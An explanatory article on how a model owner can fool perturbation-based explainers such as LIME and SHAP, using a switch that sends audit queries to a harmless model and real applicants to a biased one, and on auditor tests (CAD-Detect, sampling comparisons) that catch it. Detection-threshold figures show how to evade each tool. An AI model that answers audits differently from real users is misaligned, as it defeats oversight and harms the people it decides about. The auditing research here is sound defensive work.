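# Detecting Models That Answer Explanation Tools Differently from Real Users

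## How does a model hide its reasons from an explanation tool?

Banks, courts and other organisations use machine-learning models to decide who receives a loan or to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that an outsider can submit a record and receive a decision but cannot tell how the model reached it, because the model is too complex or its owner keeps the workings secret. An explainer is a tool that estimates how much each input feature, such as income or age, contributed to a decision. The score it gives each feature is called an attribution. An auditor, an outside party that checks the model, can use these scores to look for decisions that rest on sensitive features, such as race or gender, which should play no part.

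LIME and SHAP, two of the most prominent explanation tools, take a real input, such as an actual loan application, and send the model many altered copies of it, called perturbation queries. They infer which features mattered from the pattern of the model's answers. Because this method needs no access to the model's code or internal state, it suits outside auditors well.

The altered copies that an explanation tool sends to a model tend to look different from real applications. An owner who can tell them apart can answer the copies with a harmless model while still using a biased one for real applicants. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built the first model of this kind in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. In *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021) compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars recognised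 an emissions test and reduced emissions during it.

### From altered copies to attributions

Suppose a lender's model reads 25 features of each application. The model refuses a woman's application, and an auditor wants to know why. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an explanation tool based on the idea that even a very complicated model may behave almost like a simple linear one close to a single record. LIME works in four steps.

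1. It makes a large number of copies of the application, each with some values changed.
2. It sends every copy to the model and stores the answer.
3. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model to the answers so that the heavily weighted copies count most.
4. It reads the coefficients of the linear model as attributions. A large coefficient on income means that, around this applicant, changes in income moved the decision a good deal.

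Ribeiro and his co-authors used 5,000 altered copies of the input when they timed the explanation of a single prediction. At that rate, an audit of 200 loan decisions would send the lender a million altered applications.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a second explainer, KernelSHAP (the version of SHAP that works on any model), solves the same fitting problem. Both tools look for the linear model $g$ that minimises

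$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i .$$

Here $f$ is the lender's model, $x$ is the application under study, $z$ is one altered copy of it, and $z'$ is that copy in the simplified form that the linear model takes as input. There are $M$ features, and the attributions are $\phi_i$. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ sets how much the copy counts, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) extended the result to eight popular explainers. All eight approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood they sample and the error they minimise.

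LIME and KernelSHAP make the copies differently. On tabular data, LIME adds independent random noise from a bell curve to every feature. On text it deletes words, and on images it greys out patches. KernelSHAP keeps some of the applicant's values and replaces the rest with values from a background set, usually the centres of clusters in the training data, then averages the model's answers over that set. In the simplified form $z'$, a one marks a kept value and a zero marks a replaced value.

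The weights differ too. LIME uses $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ a width, so that a copy far from the applicant hardly counts. Its penalty caps the number of features in the explanation. KernelSHAP drops the penalty and uses

$$\pi_x(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)},$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of values kept. Distance plays no part in this formula. For an application with 25 features, a copy that keeps 24 of the applicant's values has a weight of 0.04, and a copy that keeps a single one has exactly the same weight. A copy that keeps twelve has a weight of about 0.00000003, although there are over five million ways to make one.

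The odd-looking weights are chosen so that the coefficients come out as Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, these divide a joint payoff among the players by averaging what each player adds over all the orders in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other attributions of this additive form satisfy three conditions they considered desirable. One of these conditions, local accuracy, requires the attributions to add up exactly to the difference between the model's answer for this applicant and its baseline answer $\phi_0$. LIME does not guarantee this.

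### Why many copies look unreal

An input is off-distribution when it is unlike the real inputs, for instance because it combines feature values that do not occur together. KernelSHAP produces such inputs because of one shortcut. By its definition, the tool should fill in an overwritten value with one that is plausible given the values it kept. Since that is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee allow an approximation that treats the features as independent:

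$$E\bigl[f(z)\mid z_S\bigr]\;\approx\;E_{z_{\bar S}}\bigl[f(z)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the set of kept features and $\bar S$ the set of overwritten ones. On the left, the replacements respect what the tool already knows about the applicant. On the right, they can come from anybody. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja illustrate the consequence with a dataset of two features, the size of a house and its price. A tool that explains the valuation of a large house, and overwrites the price without regard to the size, will generate a string of large houses at very low prices. Anyone who knows the housing market can see that they are artificial.

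LIME breaks the links between features in another way, by adding noise to each feature independently. Suppose that two features have a correlation of 0.8 among real records, and that the noise is as wide as each feature's natural spread. The noise doubles the variance of both features but leaves their covariance unchanged, so the correlation among the noisy copies drops to 0.4. The noise can also produce impossible values, such as a fractional or negative number of previous convictions.

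Slack and colleagues showed the difference in the COMPAS data, which contains records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and their scores from a risk-assessment tool that courts in some US states use. They pooled the real records with copies that LIME had made of them and applied principal component analysis, which reduces data with many features to the few directions in which the data vary most. On the resulting two-dimensional plot, the copies spread out in a clearly different pattern from the real records. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the plot and got the same result, as did Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) in *SHLIME*.

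Principal component analysis does not use information about which points are copies. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja infer that if it still shows a gap between the copies and the real data, a classifier trained on examples of both should find that gap easily. The plots cover only LIME's copies, however. KernelSHAP leaves part of each record unchanged, so its copies may be closer to the real data, and evidence that an owner can recognise them has to come from experiments with the switch itself.

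### The switch

A scaffolded model joins a biased model $b$ to a harmless model $\psi$ by means of a detector $d$, which judges whether an input looks like a real one:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } d(x)=1 \text{ (the input looks real)}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Real applicants get the decisions of $b$, while the explainer's copies go to $\psi$. The explainer correctly fits a linear model to the answers it receives and reports which features account for them. Since nearly all those answers come from $\psi$, the attributions describe $\psi$, which makes no decisions about real applicants.

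In the lender example, the model decides real applications by gender alone, refusing women and accepting men. It decides altered copies by the loan's share of the applicant's income, refusing when that share is high. If half the people in KernelSHAP's background set are women, half have a high loan share, and the detector catches every altered copy, then the baseline is 0.5, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The attributions for a woman whom the lender refused are then as follows.

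| | Gender | Loan share of income | Each of the other 23 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model without a switch | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaffolded model, her loan share is high | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Scaffolded model, her loan share is low | 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.04 |

Without a switch, KernelSHAP correctly attributes the whole refusal to gender. With a high loan share, the switch hides this reason completely. Both models would have refused this woman, so the real decision agrees with everything the auditor sees on the copies, and KernelSHAP attributes the refusal to the size of the loan.

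In the bottom row, the harmless model would have accepted the woman, but her unaltered application is a real input, so it went to the biased model, which refused her. Local accuracy requires KernelSHAP's attributions to account for that refusal. The results on the copies provide no basis for assigning the unexplained remainder to any particular feature, so KernelSHAP spreads it evenly, giving one twenty-fifth, or 0.04, to each feature, including gender. An auditor who ranks features by the size of their attributions still finds the loan share on top. But the signs of the attributions make little sense, because the main factor counts toward acceptance while 24 features with identical small scores add up to a refusal. The even split also suggests how a sensitive feature can rank second or third on KernelSHAP's list even when the switch has worked as intended. LIME doesn't require its attributions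 to add up to the model's output, and the real application is one of thousands of points in its fit.

### What the 2020 experiments found

Slack and colleagues tested the switch on three datasets from areas where a biased model could do serious harm. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja reused the set-up and describe its details.

| Dataset | Records | Features | The biased model decides by | The harmless model decides by |
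|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (risk of reoffending) | 6,172 defendants | 7 | race | one or two random features |
| Communities and Crime (rate of violent crime) | 1,994 US communities | 100 | white share of the population | one or two random features |
| German Credit (loan risk) | 1,000 applicants | 25 | gender | loan rate as a share of income |

Each biased model used only the sensitive feature. The COMPAS model, for instance, rated defendants as high risk if they were African American. The random features in the harmless models were columns of zeros and ones that the experimenters had added to the data and that had no connection with race. The lender described above is a version of the German Credit case.

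For each test record, the experimenters noted the three features with the highest attributions, in order. Chauhan and colleagues recount that LIME and SHAP both ranked the sensitive feature first for the biased model on its own. For the scaffolded model, importance shifted to the unrelated features on all three datasets, even though that model still matched the biased one almost perfectly on real records. How far the sensitive feature fell in the ranking depended on the accuracy of the owner's detector.

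Chauhan and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment in 2025 and obtained a top-three chart very similar to the original. They worked largely with the code that Slack's group had published, so this shows that the result is reproducible, but it is weaker evidence that the result would hold with a different implementation. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja ran the attack on all three datasets and counted the owner as successful whenever the explainer ranked a feature other than the sensitive one first. By that count the owner succeeds even when the sensitive feature ranks second, although a top-three chart would still show it and an attentive auditor might well ask about it.

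Two features of the design limit how far the results generalize. A model that uses only one feature is the easiest case to interpret, because it is clear which feature should rank first. A real lender's model would more likely combine gender with income, savings and employment, so its attributions would be ambiguous even without tampering. An auditor would also have good reason to be suspicious on learning that a bail decision depended mainly on a column of random values. German Credit is the more realistic test in this respect, because the harmless model there uses a feature that a bank could defend.

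### What the owner depends on

An owner who wants to hide a model's reasons behind a switch needs a way to tell an explainer's queries from real users' inputs. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes a plausible audit in which the auditor sends queries through an ordinary interface and gets back only the final decision, without a score (label-only access). The owner sees only the queries and does not know which explainer the auditor is using or when the audit is taking place, so it has to recognize the audit from what the inputs look like. This is often possible because common explainers tend to send queries that look unlike real records, and the owner has plenty of its own customers' records to compare them with.

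The detector can go wrong in two ways. If it mistakes a copy for a real application, a biased answer enters the data to which the explainer fits its linear model. If it mistakes a real application for a copy, a woman receives a loan that the lender meant to refuse her, so the model loses some of the bias its owner wanted to keep. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja point out that a few records on which the deception fails would be enough to raise the alarm. An auditor who runs the explainer on 200 refusals and finds gender ranked first in ten of them has grounds for an investigation, even though the deception worked on the other 95 per cent.

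The owner also needs the auditor to rely on the altered copies. Han and colleagues proved a limit on what an auditor can infer from them. Let $d(\mathcal G, f)$ be the worst error, over all possible inputs, that even the best available linear model makes in imitating the model $f$. If an explanation fits $f$ closely in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least $d(\mathcal G, f)$. An explanation therefore describes the model only on the inputs that the tool sampled, and unless the model is linear, the explanation must be wrong on some other inputs. For honest models, this is a reason to choose the neighbourhood carefully. The owner of a scaffolded model uses it to hide the model's reasons, by arranging for the explanation to be right about the copies and wrong about the applicants.

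An auditor with records of the lender's real decisions could find the bias without an explainer. A count of refusals by gender would show that the lender rejected every woman and accepted every man. The switch would not hide this, because the biased model made all of those decisions. Auditors use explainers partly because they often lack such records, and partly because a count over many applicants doesn't show why one of them was refused. When a rejected applicant asks for the reason, the tool builds its answer from the model's responses to thousands of invented applications.

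## Can an auditor catch the switch by scoring answers to the tool's queries?

A scaffolded model follows one rule for real applicants and another for an explainer's copies, so an auditor who learns how the model treats real applicants can look for answers to copies that break the pattern. Carmichael and Scheirer built a test on this idea and published it in the 2023 AAAI conference proceedings. As far as they knew, it was the first way to check whether a company answers an explainer in good faith. The test has two components. KNN-CAD scores single answers, and CAD-Detect compares the scores of many answers to reach a verdict on the model. Both need only the model's labels.

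### Judging an answer together with its input

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for records that differ from the rest. An auditor who ran it on LIME's queries would find many strange loan applications, but LIME generates these itself, so the same ones would appear whether or not the lender was honest.

Comparing overall refusal rates can also fail. Suppose half of the real applicants are women and half of the altered copies have a high loan share. The biased model refuses half of the applicants and the harmless model refuses half of the copies, so the rates match even though a different model made each set of decisions. An honest lender, however, might refuse far more copies than applicants because the copies include more people with a large loan and a small income.

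The auditor therefore has to ask whether each decision is unusual for the application that received it. A conditional anomaly is an observation that is unusual in its context. A temperature of 30 °C is normal in Madrid in July and very strange there in January. For a model's decisions, the set of conditional anomalies is

$$\mathcal A=\{(x,y)\;:\;P(y\mid x)<\tau\},$$

where $x$ is an application, $y$ is the decision on it, and $\tau$ is a small threshold below which a decision counts as abnormal for that application.

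Carmichael and Scheirer credit Song and colleagues with the first detector for such anomalies, in 2007. That detector described the contexts with one set of bell curves and the observations with another, and learned which curves went together. Later detectors often use neural networks, which need a lot of data. Most detectors work poorly with categorical features, such as type of employment or previous offence, which are common in credit and court records. If the model returns only labels, the auditor also has to estimate $P(y\mid x)$ from its decisions on similar applicants.

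### KNN-CAD scores one answer

The auditor first collects real records, which are unlikely to overlap with the owner's training data, and sends them to the model. These records and the model's decisions on them define normal behaviour. The auditor doesn't need examples of deception or need to know whether the decisions were right. Carmichael and Scheirer contrast this with a method that Schneider, Meske and Vlachos proposed in 2022 for catching manipulated image explanations. That method used an ensemble of 35 neural networks and, in one version, required examples already labelled as manipulated or genuine.

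When the model answers a new query, KNN-CAD takes these steps.

1. It finds the $k$ real records closest to the query. The experiments used $k=15$ and measured distance by adding up the absolute differences across all features, after rescaling each feature to the same spread.
2. It divides these neighbours into those that received the same decision as the query and those that received the other one.
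3. It reduces each group to a single distance, for instance the mean, the median or the largest.
4. It calculates the score

$$s=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}}+d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the distance to neighbours with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to neighbours with the other decision. The score lies between 0 and 1, and a low score marks an abnormal answer.

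Suppose an altered loan application is 0.2 from its refused neighbours and 0.8 from its approved ones. If the lender approves it, the approved neighbours share its decision, and the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.20. If the lender refuses it, the score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. The application is equally unusual in both cases, so the difference in score comes entirely from the lender's answer.

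Carmichael and Scheirer derive this formula by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two distances and applying the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result looks like a probability, but a model won't necessarily give an answer with a score of 0.20 in one case out of five. For a model with more than two possible decisions, the method compares the given decision with each alternative and averages the results. For a model that returns a number, the auditor first sorts the numbers into bins.

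When all fifteen neighbours received the same decision, the method treats the distance to neighbours with the other decision as infinite, so an answer that agrees with the fifteen scores 1 and an answer that disagrees scores 0.

When the neighbours are divided, the score depends on the ratio of the distances, so it becomes less informative far from the real data. If the application in the example were five units further from every neighbour, its distances would be 5.2 and 5.8, and a refusal would score 0.53 instead of 0.80. An honest answer to an unrealistic copy can therefore look less normal than the same answer to a realistic one.

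The experiments also summarised each group by its largest distance, which can favour the answer that fewer neighbours support. Suppose a copy has fifteen neighbours. Fourteen are refused applicants, the farthest at a distance of 0.8, and one is an approved applicant at 0.3. A refusal matches most of the neighbours, yet it scores 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8) = 0.27, while an approval scores 0.73. This happens because the larger group usually contains the farthest neighbour and so gets the larger distance. The scores are most trustworthy where the neighbours agree. In a separate analysis of the Communities and Crime data, Carmichael and Scheirer found that the smallest distance separated honest and scaffolded models best, although the margin was similar for every choice.

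### CAD-Detect gives a verdict on the model

A single low score is weak evidence of a switch, since honest models also make surprising decisions about real people. KNN-CAD sets its cut-off for single answers so that the lowest-scoring tenth of the real records fall below it. CAD-Defend, a companion method, uses this cut-off to throw out suspicious copies before the explainer uses them. CAD-Detect uses averages instead.

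1. It sets aside a tenth of the auditor's real records and uses the other nine tenths as the pool of possible neighbours.
2. It scores the model's decisions on the records it set aside. This shows how normal the model's answers look on real people.
3. It makes the explainer's altered copies of those same records, sends them to the model and scores the answers against the same pool.
4. It compares the two sets of scores and flags the model if the copies score sufficiently lower.

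For the comparison, CAD-Detect draws a cumulative curve for each set. The height of the curve at $s$, written $F(s)$, is the share of answers that score $s$ or less. A set with many low scores has a curve that rises early and so has a large area beneath it. Each of the $n$ answers lifts the curve by $1/n$ from its own score $s_i$ up to 1, so over the range from 0 to 1 the area is

$$\int_0^1 F(s)\,ds=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-s_i)=1-\bar s,$$

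where $\bar s$ is the mean score. The gap between the two areas is therefore just the drop in the mean score:

$$\Delta=a_{\text{copies}}-a_{\text{real}}=\bar s_{\text{real}}-\bar s_{\text{copies}}.$$

If the real records score 0.90 on average and the copies 0.70, the gap is 0.20. CAD-Detect flags the model when the gap reaches a threshold, $\tau_{\text{global}}$. The shape of the curves makes no difference, so a few glaring contradictions can produce the same gap as many slightly unusual answers.

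The original paper is inconsistent about the direction of the comparison, and readers should follow its pseudocode. A sentence in the formal definition makes the difference positive for an honest model and zero or negative for a scaffolded one, but in the pseudocode and the published results, a large positive gap indicates a switch.

The COMPAS experiment shows roughly how large the gap could be. Its harmless model decides at random, so it agrees with the biased model about half the time. If the owner's detector identified every copy and every record had unanimous neighbours, half of the copies would score 1 and half would score 0, while all real records would score 1. The gap would then be 0.5, compared with 0 for a model without a switch. The measured gaps are smaller than 0.5 for scaffolded models and, with LIME, larger than 0 for honest ones.

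### The gaps on eight models

Carmichael and Scheirer used the three datasets from the 2020 attack. Three of their models had no switch and applied the biased rule to every input, copies included. They were honest only in that they used the same rule for the auditor as for everyone else. CAD-Detect should pass such a model, and LIME or SHAP should then reveal its bias. The other five models were scaffolded, with one for German Credit and two each for COMPAS and for Communities and Crime. Their harmless models used either one or two random columns.

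| Explainer | Dataset | Gap without a switch | Gap with a switch, one harmless feature | Gap with a switch, two harmless features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| LIME | German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | – |
| LIME | Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| SHAP | COMPAS | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| SHAP | German Credit | −0.05 | 0.12 | – |
| SHAP | Communities and Crime | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

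In all ten comparisons, the scaffolded model has a larger gap than the honest model on the same data. The difference ranges from 0.03, for LIME on Communities and Crime, to 0.27, for SHAP on COMPAS. This consistency is the best evidence for the method because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But an auditor can't make the same comparison, because it requires a copy of the owner's model with the switch removed.

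An auditor needs one threshold that works for new models. With SHAP's queries, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 separates the honest models from the scaffolded ones without error. With LIME's, the threshold has to be above 0.11 and at most 0.12, because the honest COMPAS model has a gap of 0.11, the scaffolded Communities and Crime models have gaps of only 0.12, and CAD-Detect flags any model whose gap equals or exceeds the threshold.

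That window is about as wide as the random variation between runs. Over ten trials, the gaps for the honest COMPAS model and for the scaffolded Communities and Crime models each had a standard deviation of 0.01. If the variation follows a bell curve and the trials are independent, the honest model will have a larger gap than a given scaffolded model in roughly one run out of four. This estimate is rough because the published figures have only two decimal places.

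Carmichael and Scheirer also found both windows in hindsight. They calculated the gaps for all eight models, then worked out which thresholds would have made no mistakes, and did not try those thresholds on further models. Three honest models are too few to estimate a false alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged 63 per cent of honest models would still clear all three about one time in twenty. A test that missed 45 per cent of scaffolded models would also catch all five about one time in twenty. Even these figures are too favourable to the method, because they assume that the threshold was fixed in advance.

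SHAP's queries give a much wider safety margin than LIME's. LIME's copies lie further from the real records because LIME alters every feature, while KernelSHAP alters only some. As Carmichael and Scheirer point out, a large gap for an honest model indicates that many of the copies are off-distribution. The small negative gaps for SHAP mean that its copies look slightly more normal than the real records, probably because the cluster centres that supply KernelSHAP's replacement values lie in crowded regions where most neighbours agree.

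SHAP's advantage over LIME depends on the data. When Carmichael and Scheirer varied the settings of KNN-CAD on Communities and Crime, the margin between scaffolded and honest models was about five times as large with SHAP as with LIME. On COMPAS the margins were closer, at 0.22 to 0.27 with SHAP and 0.19 with LIME. An auditor who can choose should still prefer SHAP's queries, although the owner's detector has more trouble recognising them, so fewer may trigger the switch.

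On Communities and Crime, the choice of distance formula made very little difference. The number of neighbours, $k$, mattered more. The gaps shrank as $k$ grew, and the margin was largest when $k$ was small but greater than one. The main experiments used the largest distance in each group, which was not the best option in this analysis. Better settings might therefore widen the LIME window, but an auditor would have to choose them on one group of models and confirm them on another.

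### How much a single score reveals

Carmichael and Scheirer also measured how well the scores identify the individual answers that came from the harmless model. The ideal score for a query is 1 if the biased model answered it and 0 if the harmless model did. They averaged the squared difference between the ideal and actual scores, giving real records and copies equal weight, and subtracted the result from 1, so that 1 is perfect.

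For the scaffolded models, this measure ranges from 0.61 to 0.81. A detector that gave every answer a score of 0.5 would reach 0.75. KNN-CAD does slightly better on COMPAS and on Communities and Crime, but worse on German Credit, where it reaches 0.70 with LIME and 0.61 with SHAP.

Part of this weakness is unavoidable. When the harmless model makes the same decision the biased model would have made, the answer is normal for that applicant, and no method that uses only decisions could detect that it came from a different model. If the harmless model agrees with the biased model half of the time, even a perfect detector of unusual answers would score 1 on half of the switched copies and reach only 0.75 by this measure.

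CAD-Detect can still work because it averages thousands of weak signals. But an auditor who gets a positive result cannot say with confidence which answers the lender falsified. If the case went to a regulator or a court, the evidence would be a difference between two averages.

### How many records and queries the test needs

Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that the realistic records an auditor needs can be expensive or hard to collect, and that a model's owner may charge for queries. They therefore used the COMPAS data to test how far the auditor could cut down on both.

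Carmichael and Scheirer found that KNN-CAD's performance hardly fell when they used only 10 per cent of the data, at most about 600 defendants. This is encouraging, but they plotted the measure for single scores, which is only 0.77 to 0.81 on the scaffolded COMPAS models even with the full data, so it had little room to fall. COMPAS also has few features, whereas Communities and Crime has 100, so even a community's nearest neighbour in that data may be quite different from it. LIME's margin is also smallest on Communities and Crime, and they do not report how the test performs there with fewer records.

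For the copies, they tracked the margin between the scaffolded and honest COMPAS models while varying the number of perturbation queries from about a hundred to more than a hundred thousand. More queries mainly made the result steadier, and the variance levelled off above 1,000 queries. LIME sends several times that many to explain one decision, so an auditor who has already explained a few dozen decisions can reuse those answers and only needs to query the real records.

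The number of real records set aside for comparison may matter more than the number of copies, because the gap is a difference between two averages. An auditor with 600 records would use 540 as possible neighbours and have 60 left to estimate the average score for real people. If those 60 scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have a standard error of about 0.04, four times the width of the LIME window. The published run-to-run variation of 0.01 probably does not include this uncertainty, because Carmichael and Scheirer attribute it to the explainers' random copies, the random columns and the owner's detector, and do not mention drawing new real records for each trial.

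A burst of thousands of queries, or a long run of near-identical applications, could alert the owner to the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer recommend limiting the query rate and mixing copies of different records, so that consecutive queries don't come from the same neighbourhood. This is practical only because the test needs relatively few copies. Mixing the queries does not help if the owner recognises the auditor by some other means, such as an account name.

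### How an honest model could fail

CAD-Detect assumes that an honest model treats a copy much as it treats the nearest real records. This assumption is reasonable near the data, but many of an explainer's queries are far from any real record.

An honest lender might refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed a third of their income. Nearly all of its real applicants with large loans also have large incomes, so it approves them. KernelSHAP takes one such application, keeps the large loan and replaces the income with a medium one. The lender refuses this copy, as it would refuse a real person with the same figures. But the copy's closest neighbours are people with large loans and large incomes or medium loans and medium incomes, all of whom the lender approved, so the refusal scores 0. If a quarter of the copies were like this and every other answer scored 1, the gap would be 0.25, the same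 as for one of the scaffolded COMPAS models. The lender would appear to answer the tool differently from real applicants, although it applied the same rule to everyone.

The experiments don't show whether a complex honest model would stay below the threshold. All three honest models were simple rules based on one feature, yet LIME's copies still produced gaps of 0.07 to 0.11 on them, close to the 0.12 found for some scaffolded models. A commercial lending model might combine dozens of features through hundreds of decision trees, and its behaviour in empty regions could be much more erratic. An auditor could get some idea of the gap to expect from an honest model by training several on similar data and measuring their gaps, provided that they extrapolate in roughly the same way as the lender's model.

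An owner might also have an innocent reason for treating odd queries differently. Carmichael and Scheirer mention privacy and protection against model extraction, in which a competitor rebuilds the model from its answers to many queries. If a company returned a fallback decision whenever an input looked artificial, CAD-Detect would be right to flag the switch. The result would show that the company treats real applicants and copies differently, but not that it is hiding discrimination. The auditor would still have to find out what the model does with real applicants.

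An auditor is more likely to make the opposite error, missing a switch, if the owner uses it only some of the time, because the ordinary answers then raise the average score. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test this case, but they cite Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, who found that occasional manipulation of explanations can be hard to detect.

### Later tests and related detectors

Other researchers have done little to check these results. Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, ran CAD-Detect against their own version of the 2020 attack on four datasets and obtained gaps of 0.19 to 0.22, well above their threshold of about 0.11. But they give no gap for a clean model. Their accuracy for the attack is also exactly 0.10 percentage points below another model's on every dataset, which would be a strange coincidence if they had trained and tested the models separately. Chauhan and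 colleagues, who repeated the attack in 2025, do not cite Carmichael and Scheirer's paper.

CAD-Detect would work with any method that scores an answer given its input, not only KNN-CAD. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) instead uses a trained classifier to judge from a single query and answer whether the answer is false.

*Deceiving Post-Hoc Explainable AI (XAI) Methods in Network Intrusion Detection* (Senevirathna, Siniarski et al., 2024) describes a simpler test. The study used a scaffolded model in software that sorts network traffic into normal activity and attacks, hiding the software's reliance on one traffic feature behind an unrelated one. To detect the switch, the auditor sends real and altered records separately and measures the statistical distance between the two sets of answers.

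This test needs no search for neighbours, but it ignores which input produced each answer. If it compares only the proportions of the answers, it would miss the lender that refuses half of the real applicants because they are women and half of the copies because their loans are large. It could also flag an honest model if the copies are riskier than the real applicants. The poster by Senevirathna and colleagues plots the distance against the spread of the noise in the altered records, which the auditor controls. It leaves choosing a threshold for future work.

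## Does an explanation that changes with the sampling method reveal a gamed model?

CAD-Detect tests whether a model is gamed but does not identify the feature the owner is hiding, which an auditor can find by comparing two explanations of the same decisions. The auditor produces one explanation using copies that lie far from real inputs and the other using copies that lie close to them, then compares the sensitive feature's rank in each. LIME's random noise supplies the far copies. A method such as Neighborhood SHAP can supply the near ones, since it takes its replacement values from records similar to the one under study.

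The owner's detector should catch most of the far copies, so the harmless model answers them. Many of the near copies pass as real and go to the biased model. If the loan share ranks first and gender fourteenth with far copies, but gender ranks first with near ones, the auditor has a warning and knows which feature to investigate. If a lender openly applied the same gender rule to every input, gender would rank first both times.

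The comparison works only if the two sampling schemes fail under different conditions. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments that varied the quality of the owner's detector.

### How accurate the detector has to be

These experiments grade the detector by its F1 score. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of flagged inputs that really are copies, with recall $R$, the share of all copies that the detector flags:

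$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose an owner tests its detector on 1,000 copies and 1,000 real applications, and the detector flags 800 inputs, of which 600 are copies. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1. A detector that flagged all 2,000 inputs would also have an F1 of 0.67, even though the biased model would then never be used on a real applicant. F1 is therefore a rough guide to how well a switch works.

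Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained detectors of varying quality on the COMPAS data and counted how often race came out as the most important feature. With LIME, race ranked first until the detector's F1 reached about 0.8, then abruptly lost first place. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race from it completely. In the 2025 replication by Chauhan and colleagues, LIME failed sharply above about 0.75 and SHAP degraded slowly from about 0.5. These thresholds are approximate readings from plotted curves, so the small differences between the studies mean little.

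LIME fails suddenly because its weights change smoothly, but their ranking flips when the detector catches half of the copies. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME gave race a weight of 0.42, ignoring the sign, when the biased model answered every copy. With the switch in place, it gave 0.42 to the random column and nothing to race. If a weaker detector catches 40 per cent of the copies at random, the linear fit mixes the two sets of answers, so race gets about 0.25 and the random column about 0.17. Race still ranks first, but at 60 per cent the two weights are reversed. An auditor who records weights as well as ranks may notice the loss earlier.

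SHAP's slower decline probably comes from how it makes copies. KernelSHAP keeps part of each record, and how real the copy looks depends on the record, so race stops being the top-ranked feature for some defendants well before others.

Each of the two curves uses detectors trained against a single explainer, so the pair does not describe one owner at two moments. LIME's copies are much easier to recognise than SHAP's. When Carmichael and Scheirer rebuilt the attack, the COMPAS detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on real records and on copies) of 0.99 against LIME and 0.82 against SHAP. A realistic owner would therefore fool LIME almost completely but SHAP only partly.

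### Running LIME and SHAP side by side

The simplest version of the check runs LIME and SHAP unmodified and compares their explanations. Switches that Slack and colleagues built against LIME did not work against SHAP, and switches built against SHAP had mixed success against LIME. If a model's owner had prepared only for LIME, the auditor would see a random column at the top of LIME's list and race at the top of SHAP's.

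LIME and SHAP might still give different explanations even if the model's owner had prepared for both tools. On COMPAS, with one random column in the harmless model, the LIME switch removed race from first place for every defendant in the test set, while the SHAP switch did so for 84 per cent. With two random columns, the SHAP switch did so for only 67 per cent. If one switch worked as well against each tool as these separate switches did, LIME and SHAP would still disagree about the top feature for 16 to 33 per cent of defendants.

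Models built to hide from SHAP also followed the biased rule less closely than those built to hide from LIME. On real records, they gave the same answer as the rule 91 per cent of the time in COMPAS, 80 per cent in German Credit and 75 per cent in Communities and Crime. The models built against LIME matched the rule on every real record in all three datasets.

Comparing two settings of the same tool doesn't help an auditor detect a gamed model. Slack's group changed the width of LIME's neighbourhood and its distance formula, and the attack worked equally well, because these settings change the weight of each perturbed copy but not its position. Building SHAP's background set from 5 or 15 clusters instead of 10 also made no difference, and using a background of zeros made the deception stronger.

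Chauhan and colleagues tried to exploit the difference between the tools by merging them. Their explainer, SHLIME, multiplies each feature's LIME attribution by its SHAP attribution. They report that its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the detector's F1 reached about 0.75, and then declined more gently than LIME's. Their preprint is small, with one dataset and a biased model that uses only race. The detectors were trained to recognise LIME's copies or SHAP's, but none was trained against the combination. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents a fair comparison with LIME and SHAP.

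Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also hides disagreements that a consistency check needs to detect. If LIME gives race a weight of zero, the product is zero whatever SHAP found, so the auditor can't tell whether the two methods disagreed.

### Changing only the copies

LIME and SHAP use different perturbed copies of an input, weight those copies differently, and produce attributions that measure different things, so a disagreement between them can have several causes. An auditor can eliminate some of these causes by keeping one explainer and changing only the copies it uses.

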